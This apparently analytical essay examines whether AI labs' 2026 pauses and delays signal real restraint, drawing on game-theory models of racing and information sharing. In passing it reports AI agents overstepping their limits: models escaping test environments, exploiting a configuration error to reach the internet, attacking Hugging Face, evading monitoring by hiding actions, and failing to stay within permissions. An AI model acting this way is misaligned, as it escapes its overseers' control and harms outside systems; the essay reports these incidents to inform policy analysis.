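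In the same month that it dropped the pledge, Anthropic began to hold back its Mythos model. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, traces that year's slowdowns to the Mythos models, which were a breakthrough in both protecting and attacking computer systems. Anthropic held Mythos back until June, according to Tech Trenches. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

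If Amodei is right about how much of its lead Anthropic lost, no lab gave up more through restraint that year. Outsiders could see that Mythos was not on general sale, but the size of the lost lead is his own estimate. Anthropic also had reasons to hold Mythos back that were unrelated to reassuring rivals, since a model that helped criminals break into banks would have been a disaster for the company.

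Holding back a release also doesn't stop a lab from using the model to build the next one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Tech Trenches notes that METR found its evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Even so, Anthropic seems to have sped up its research the same year it gave up sales of Mythos.

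Amodei's account implies that rivals closed part of the gap while Mythos was on hold. A prisoner's dilemma predicts this, but the rivals only had to continue at their usual speed. They also had not yet said they agreed with slowing down, since the employees' letter and the endorsements of Amodei's essay came later.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company slowed the release and told the White House. Axios said this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing progress on one of its models because of cyber risks.

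Eleven days later, OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning, training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. Smaller runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

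OpenAI said its new safeguards came at "great cost", without giving a figure. Experts told Fortune that it had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The running costs may matter more. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to inference, the computing needed to run a model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A racer would resent the running costs more than a two-week pause, though it too would need some way to control its agents.

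In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. It then closed the routes they found to the live internet.

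OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A rival that was matching OpenAI's pause and relying on its announcements would have held back for those three weeks while OpenAI was training again. Outsiders also had little way to check what OpenAI had fixed. In a pilot review, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

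OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Customers don't want such a model either, so even a lab committed to racing might have shelved it. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November, so its best product was delayed by a matter of weeks. Meta put off a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Zuckerberg cited that delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He was describing a company that looks after its own models, which a lab could do in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

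OpenAI's pauses are perhaps a better test of its rivals than of OpenAI, because incidents largely determined when the pauses came. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma should have pushed ahead while OpenAI was paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the second pause, which is too soon for the launch to have been a response. By late October, Anthropic had decided to postpone its own next big training run.

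That is the closest thing in 2026 to one lab matching another's restraint, and it is modest evidence for assurance payoffs. But Anthropic did not present its delay as a response to OpenAI's. It had also had its own incidents, in which four of its models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems. Afterwards it suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning.

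### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic delayed it to protect the model's weights from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

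Five weeks later, Amodei wrote in a second essay that the delay was for at least six weeks, from November to January, and was also meant to improve alignment. He wrote that no security incident had caused it and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

A lab committed to racing would also want to protect its weights, because a rival that stole them would catch up at once. So a delay for security, even an expensive one, is a poor signal that a lab is willing to hold back. A delay for alignment is a better signal, but the report of the prospectus mentions only theft.

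Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) reports that in his group's model of AI progress, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

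Both could be right. Releasing a model later could cost Anthropic a lot of sales and still barely change when someone builds superintelligent AI. But a lab committed to racing cares most about building it first. If looking trustworthy delays the lab by two or three days, it can easily accept that.

Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from work on making its models more capable to teams working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are about 2% of its staff, though they would be a larger share of its researchers. Rivals could partly check such a change, since they recruit from the same pool of people. It is also harder to fake than a date, because engineers who have moved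 to safety teams are no longer building the next model.

### Could the delay be fake?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining begins, so Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for either. Anthropic alone also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time and computing power for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway.

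One reply is that a false prospectus would be legally risky, and for that reason even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. Another commenter expects that an employee would expose an outright fake.

The legal risk helps more if fake delays would otherwise be common. Suppose a rival thinks Anthropic is 60% likely to prefer mutual restraint. It also thinks a lab with that preference has a 50% chance of announcing a real delay, while a committed racer has a 10% chance of announcing a real delay and a 30% chance of announcing a fake one. The announcement should then raise the rival's estimate to only 65%. If fear of the law cuts the chance of a fake to 5%, the estimate should rise to 83%. In the running example, that could move the rival from just below the trust threshold of 67% to well above it.

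The law punishes false statements to investors, but Anthropic could truthfully say that it had put off a training run even if it had little use for the run until January. The prospectus is therefore good evidence that the schedule changed, but weaker evidence that the delay hurt Anthropic.

The rest of the filing is less reassuring to rivals. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will not otherwise limit the pace of frontier development on its own. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's business depends on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A rival could take this as a plan to race, but a lab that would rather slow down could equally have the same plan if it expected the others to keep going.

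### The 14-day wait

Anthropic has a 14-day rule on using new frontier models to improve future ones. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

By this measure the rule would slow Anthropic down more than the six-week delay, and in the activity that Anthropic says its business depends on. That makes it the more promising signal. But Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, so it can end it at any time. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which research that is. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the two weeks or to publish a log of what the new model did in them. Anthropic announced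 the rule on 30 November, so by early December it had given up little or nothing by following it.

### New models all the same

The labs kept releasing models throughout the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 5.5 despite Amodei's call for a slower pace, a sequence that Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* highlights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November while delaying its next pretraining run.

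Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) describes how closely the labs were competing. After GPT-6 Astra came out, Fable 5.2 beat it on some programming tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability and cost less per use at launch. On 17 November OpenAI replied with GPT-6.2 Astra and cut its prices by 20%. Fable 5.2 then led the index with 65 points, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 62, Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and GPT-6 Astra with about 57.

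OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks after Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the pretraining delay, and 13 days before Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, however, presents the new models as giving better results at lower cost, which sounds like ordinary competition for customers.

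A prisoner's dilemma would produce this pattern, with every lab praising restraint and none giving up a sale. But labs may also treat releases and training runs differently. A lab could want everyone to delay the next generation of models while selling the current one as hard as it can, as Anthropic appears to have done in November. A rival that judged Anthropic only by its product launches would miss its interest in a delay.

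Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months and still made the highest-scoring model in November. OpenAI stopped part of its training twice and shelved a model, and it came second. A lab that feared it would never recover from holding back alone should take this as evidence that S is higher than it thought, at least for pauses of weeks or a few months, though perhaps not for a pause of a year. If S in the running example were 1 instead of 0, the trust threshold would fall from 67% to 50%.

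Most of the year's acts of restraint fail the test of a costly signal on at least one count:

| Act | Was it costly? | Could outsiders check it? | Did an incident force it? | What did rivals do next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | Yes, by Amodei's estimate | They could see that it was not on general sale | No, but the model itself was dangerous | Closed part of the gap |
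| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Hardly | Largely | Anthropic later delayed a run, for its own stated reasons |
| OpenAI stops frontier training, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Hardly, and it announced the restart late | Yes | The same |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A few weeks without a new flagship | They could see that it did not come out | Poor results in internal tests did | No clear reply |
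| Meta delays a Muse model | Unclear | Hardly | Safety and security concerns did | No clear reply |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | Disputed | No, though the prospectus carries legal risk | No, according to Amodei | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and proposed shared limits |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule, from 30 November | Not yet | No | No | Too early to tell |

The labs came closer to matching each other in giving outsiders access than in slowing down. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, had called for similar steps across the industry. Such access does little to slow a lab down, so even labs in a prisoner's dilemma might agree to it.

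### Incidents, politics and share sales

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice, for reasons that aren't obvious. The same is probably true of its rivals. When several labs seemed to slow down at once in August, Siegler writes, cynics suggested that the labs might be trying to keep newcomers out, rein in their spending before selling shares, or cope with a shortage of computing power.

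The spending explanation doesn't fit Anthropic well. At the end of June, it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had also signed cloud computing contracts worth around $450 billion, most of which it can't cancel, so it has to pay for the chips whether or not it trains a new model. A shortage of computing power is a more plausible explanation, because delaying pretraining frees chips for paying customers.

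The share price doesn't show that the delay was painless either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's second essay. Tech Trenches took a rise that morning as a sign that investors saw no cost in a six-week delay. But investors had known since October that Anthropic was delaying pretraining by more than a month, so the rise can hardly have been a reaction to the delay.

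Political pressure is harder to separate from the labs' own wishes. In August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and a lab that expects such vetting may delay a model without wanting to. Anthropic's pretraining delay was due to end in January, around the time a new Congress would be seated, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the timing was deliberate. A lab committed to racing that feared strict laws would have had good reason to look restrained until then.

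Labs have so many reasons to slow down that some slowdowns will look like responses to others by chance. If rivals announce an average of one delay a month between them, at random times and for their own reasons, there is about a 75% chance that at least one will fall in the six weeks after any given lab slows down. Ruling out coincidence would take several matched delays, or a lab saying that it was slowing down because another had.

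Anthropic's rivals also had little time to react to its pretraining delay, which they had known about for less than six weeks by early December. The delay is the only clear case in 2026 of a lab putting off training after its rivals had publicly called for a slower pace and, by its own account, without an incident forcing it to. The rivals' failure to announce a matching delay by then is some evidence that one lab's restraint does not quickly lead others to hold back. It is only weak evidence that they want to race, because a lab with assurance payoffs might also wait to see whether the delay was real.

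A better test will come in January. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by then. If Anthropic does wait, a rival that wants mutual restraint and has come to trust Anthropic should delay its own next training run, while a rival in a prisoner's dilemma should start that run as soon as it can.

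## Whether sharing information corrects the belief

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

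The heads of two frontier labs told each other in public that they would rather everyone held back. A month later, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. If the two labs had been racing only because each misread the other's wishes, the exchange should have done more to slow them. But each may have doubted that the other meant it, and neither had heard the same from Meta, OpenAI or xAI.

Labs could share information about their preferences, their models' capabilities, their safety practices, or whether they are keeping a promise. A lab that has mistaken a rival willing to cooperate for a committed racer can correct that belief by learning the rival's preferences. Learning about capabilities shows a lab who is ahead, which may tempt it to do less on safety. Learning about safety practices changes how dangerous the race looks, and so can change which game the labs are in. A lab that trusts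 its rival's motives but doubts its conduct mostly needs to know whether the rival is keeping its promises.

### Why private assurances can fall short

Even if a lab convinces a rival that it would hold back, the lab still has to know that it has succeeded, and the rival has to know that the lab knows. *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, showed how hard this is to arrange in private.

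In a version for two labs, everyone knows that lab B has assurance payoffs. Lab A has a 60% chance of having them too and is otherwise a committed racer, but only A knows which. If A has assurance payoffs, its computer notifies B's by email. The two computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one is lost, which happens to one message in ten. Each lab sees only how many messages its own computer has sent. With the running example's payoffs, a lab holds back only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so.

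If B hears nothing, there is an 87% chance that A is a committed racer, so B races. If A sends its email but gets no confirmation, either the email or the confirmation got lost. The email is slightly more likely to have been lost, at 53%, because the confirmation could get lost only if the email arrived. If the email got lost, B will race. The chance that B holds back is therefore at most 47%, so A races as well.

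B is in the same position if it got the email and confirmed it but heard nothing more. There is a 53% chance that its confirmation got lost, in which case A races, so B races too. The same reasoning applies after every further message, so both labs race no matter how many messages get through. A more reliable network doesn't help, because the chance that a lab's own last message was the one that got lost never falls below one half.

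The result depends on the trust threshold. A lab that needed only 40% confidence in its rival would hold back after sending the first email, and B would hold back on receiving it. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that someone whose screen showed 17 messages would still act as if none had arrived. Real executives would probably stop worrying after two or three messages. But the game shows why a series of private phone calls can leave more doubt than a single public statement that everyone can see everyone else hear. In laboratory experiments, messages from both players worked much better than a message from one.

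The endorsements of 12 September were public, so they didn't have this problem, but like the July letter they contained no promise to hold back if the others did.

### Experiments that corrected beliefs

Economists have tested what happens when people learn they have misjudged each other's views. In Saudi Arabia, custom gave husbands the final decision on whether their wives worked. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh in small groups. Nearly nine in ten privately agreed that women should be free to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many other men in the room agreed.

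The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Just under a third of the informed men signed their wives up, compared with just under a quarter of the others, a difference of about nine percentage points. A few months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives, and about 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. The difference in how many wives worked outside the home was small and not statistically significant.

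The men already wanted the outcome, wrongly thought that others opposed it, and acted differently once they learned otherwise. The hypothesis about AI labs predicts the same pattern, at least up to the last step.

Bursztyn and Yang (2022) reviewed dozens of such studies in *Misperceptions About Others*. Mistakes about other people's views are common, usually lean in one direction, and are larger when people judge members of another group. Telling people the truth generally corrects their beliefs and sometimes changes their behaviour. The review also found that people tend to think others share their own views. That fits the hypothesis less well, since it suggests that a lab leader who wants restraint should, if anything, overestimate how many rivals want it.

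Climate change is a closer parallel to an AI race because everyone benefits from everyone else's restraint. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) found, from interviews with about 130,000 people in 125 countries, that 69% said they would give 1% of their income each month to fight global warming. On average, people thought that only 43% of their compatriots would. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found an even larger gap in the United States, where 66% to 80% of people supported major climate policies but, on average, people estimated that support at 37% to 43%.

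Correcting these mistakes has had modest effects. Andre and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Americans divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity. Learning how many others tried to fight climate change, or thought people should, raised the average donation by a few per cent of the $450. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025), an eleven-country study by Geiger and colleagues, found that telling people the true level of public concern had little effect beyond making them slightly more willing to voice their opinion.

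Correct information can even backfire. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni and colleagues told some students in Hong Kong how many of their fellow students planned to join an upcoming protest march. Those who had underestimated the number became less likely to march themselves, perhaps because they felt they were no longer needed. A lab with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would react similarly to news that its rivals were about to slow down.

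AI labs also have far more to lose than any of these participants. A Saudi man who signed his wife up for a job service gave up a gift card and risked some disapproval. He didn't need the other men to do the same, and he could change his mind. Suppose a lab makes a mistake as large as the one in the global climate survey, and thinks there is a 43% chance that its rival will hold back when the true chance is 69%. Correcting the mistake would raise its estimate just past the 67% threshold in the running example. But if being left behind would be catastrophic for the lab, with S at −4 instead of 0, the threshold is 86% and the corrected estimate is still too low. If the lab has four rivals, each with an independent 69% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 23%.

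The participants also had no cause to suspect the researchers of lying, whereas a lab has good reason to doubt what a rival says about its own good intentions. An anonymous survey run by an outsider would come closer to the conditions in which corrections have worked.

### When knowing who is ahead adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that learning how capable one's rivals are can make a race more dangerous. In its model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if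 a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It has no reason to compete when

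s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. This is the highest safety level at which the other team won't try to overtake it. If the lead is larger than e, the leader chooses full safety. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

A team that knows only its own capability can't react to a close rival. If it is strong, it expects to win anyway and takes more care, so in equilibrium its safety level is c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose μ/(2e), again up to 1. The overall chance of disaster then depends on what the teams know:

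| What each team knows | High enmity, capability matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 4) | Lower enmity, capability matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 8% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 23% | 42% |

In the high-enmity case, a team that knows both capabilities takes risks whenever they are less than 1 apart, which happens 44% of the time. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes risks only if its capability is below 2, which requires both teams to be weak and happens 25% of the time. In the other case, weak teams are so common that not knowing the rival's capability does more harm than knowing it, and a clear leader can take fewer risks once it knows it is ahead.

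Information about preferences has a different effect in the same model. The leader's safety level depends on how much it thinks the other team would hate to lose (the other team's "enmity"). Suppose the leader thinks its rival's enmity is 1 when it is really 0.5. Correcting this mistake would let the leader double its safety level, up to full safety, without tempting its rival to overtake it. In the case with μ = 4, this would cut the chance of disaster from 23% to 12%.

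Labs could also change their preferences by agreeing to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by each firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner donates half its profits, and every firm values a donated dollar at 60 cents. A successful AI is then worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.3 to the loser, so the firms have less reason to compete over who wins. At maximum enmity and μ = 4, the chance of disaster falls from 23% to 15%, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.39 to 0.47. The pledge could be written to take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm has to go first. Bova and colleagues also find that firms rarely want to withdraw from such a pledge after learning how capable their rivals are.

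In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a small lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing victory. The race is then safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless small leads greatly improve the chance of winning. In the paper's main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous only once a lead of 0.1 gives a team about a 65% chance of winning.

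Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union were far apart in missiles, but secrecy hid the gap, and the Americans had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. In space, the two countries were close. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. He did so afterwards, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months after Sputnik. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

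Frontier labs look more like the two countries in the space race. Their best models score within a few points of each other. Each new model also improves on an existing one, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more when that is the case. But several labs have led in turn without any of them winning permanently. If that continues, a lab has less reason to gamble when it learns that a rival is close behind.

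### OpenAI's perplexity scores

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures that labs normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, shows how well each generation of OpenAI's models predicts text after pretraining. Perplexity measures the average uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A perplexity of 2 means the uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely options. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

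GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a perplexity score of about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants labs to agree on a limit, set by perplexity and other measures, that none will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he didn't propose a first limit or a date.

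A common measure would let labs define what they mean by slowing down. "We will slow down if you do" is hard to act on, while "we will not train a model that scores below 0.70" is at least specific. But if the score is loss per token, different labs' scores are hard to compare, because labs can split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one lab's software splits the file into 250 tokens and the other's into 200. The first lab would report a score of 0.80 and the second 1.00, a difference about as large as OpenAI's progress from GPT-3.5 to the models that showed new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

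Labs could fix this by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead. They would still need a common text that none of them had trained on, and a lab whose training data happened to resemble that text would look better than it was. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check the scores, as the Greek technology site Infocom notes.

Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step before they answer. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't lower perplexity, even though it makes models drastically more capable. A lab could therefore respect a limit on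 perplexity and still race in everything else. He also notes that nobody knows how low the score can go, and that small improvements in the score will mean bigger leaps in ability as models approach the floor. A fixed step in perplexity would then allow larger and larger gains in ability.

Publishing the scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage because, as Pachocki writes, they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. That makes publishing them better evidence of good faith than another essay, though a lab proud of its progress might also publish the figures to impress investors or discourage rivals. No comparable figures from other labs were available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

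OpenAI shared what Armstrong and colleagues would class as information about capability, which can make a close race more dangerous because a rival that learned it was slightly behind might hurry. The labs could instead give their scores to an outsider, who would announce only whether each was within an agreed limit. They could then check on each other without learning exactly who was ahead.

### Safety practices and the White House Accord

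Whether sharing safety practices favours restraint depends on what the labs learn. In the earlier model with a prize and a catastrophe, a lab that put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it won and 20% if its rival won was in a prisoner's dilemma. If it then learns that its rival is just as careful as it is, its payoff from mutual racing rises from −1.05 to −0.45. The lab is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and it now has less reason to fear a race. If it learns instead that its own methods are as risky as its rival's, its payoff from racing alone falls from +0.5 to −1.0. That is worse than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint, so the game becomes an assurance game.

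So reports of failures may do more for restraint than reports of good practice. Amodei wrote in September that two things had convinced him of the need to slow down: the speed at which AI was helping to build better AI, and the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He thought that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

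That is perhaps the clearest case in 2026 of shared information changing a lab leader's mind. But he learned about the danger, not about what rivals wanted. The case supports the idea that labs race partly because they underestimate the risk, which is a different mistake from the one in the hypothesis.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is mostly about safety practices. On 3 December 2026, officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying it out. CNA (2026) lists what the companies agreed to:

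- By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each is also to announce how it will introduce internal controls, including checks that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying with the Accord.

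Because the dates are public, everyone will know which companies have missed them and will know that the others know, which is an advantage over private assurances. But none of the milestones limits how fast a company may go, and none requires an auditor to tell the other companies what it finds. Hiring an auditor is cheap for a company of this size, so even a company determined to race could meet every deadline, and meeting them all would reveal less about a company than missing one.

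### Checking whether a rival keeps its word

If labs doubt each other's conduct more than each other's motives, they need to see what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin* and its sequel, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study how quickly labs would need to find out.

In the sequel, each firm sees a rival's model only when the rival deploys it, a time L after building it. Suppose two firms have been keeping pace with safety research, which advances at a fraction g of full development speed. If one secretly switches to full speed, it gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before the other notices. If g is one half and L is six months, the cheating firm gets three months ahead, about the usual gap between American frontier labs. If the rival could find out within a week, the lead would be only three and a half days.

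When the risk of disaster is intermediate, firms can sustain a slower pace only if they can detect cheating quickly enough. When the risk is lower, they race no matter how quickly they can detect cheating. When the risk is higher, they can sustain a slower pace no matter how long detection takes. Faster detection never rules out racing, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium at any delay.

*Racing to Ruin* adds each firm's suspicion that its rival may be a type that never stops developing. A firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a random delay. When trust is low, firms always race until disaster, but when trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop almost always do. When trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.

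In that middle range, a little more transparency can make things worse. If a firm knows it will soon hear when its rival has stopped, it may as well wait for that news before stopping. If both firms wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection can first destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once, then restore it when detection is so fast that a firm can stop first and count on its rival to follow almost immediately. Labs that see each other's progress every few months might therefore gain little from seeing it every few weeks, and much more from seeing it every day.

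Embedded evaluators are the most developed proposal for this kind of checking. Amodei described them as outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access to a lab, who would check whether it follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. They would also report incidents and examine both the lab's training process and its finished products. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

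Suppose several labs have promised not to begin a large training run before March. An evaluator inside each lab could check its computing schedule and electricity use, talk to engineers and publish a one-line weekly report. Rivals would learn whether the lab had kept its promise without learning how its model worked or how good it was.

The value of a clean report depends on how often the evaluator would catch a cheat. If a lab thinks its rival is 60% likely to be keeping its promise, and the evaluator would catch four cheats in five, a clean report raises the estimate to 88%. If the evaluator would catch only one in five, the estimate rises to 65%, just short of the two-thirds threshold. A clean report would be much weaker evidence if the lab being evaluated could hide its activity from evaluators or black out parts of their report.

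By December 2026, evaluators had made a start with METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI, despite redactions at one lab and unverified fixes at the other. But they had no joint limit to enforce. Bank supervisors also have legal authority, while METR needs a lab's permission and can't make it reveal what it wants to hide.

An evaluator could have settled the doubts about whether Anthropic really delayed its pretraining. It would have needed to see the original schedule, confirm that the computers were not doing equivalent work in the meantime, and tell Anthropic's rivals what it found. This would be an easy first test of whether sharing information corrects the belief, because Anthropic has already said that the delay is real.

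### What antitrust law allows

The September endorsements led four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say that the companies coordinated mainly on 12 September, when the leaders of the other three companies endorsed Amodei's essay, but that the coordination began to form with the July letter.

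The subscribers object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani reported on the case the day after it was filed, when the companies had not yet responded and the claims were untested.

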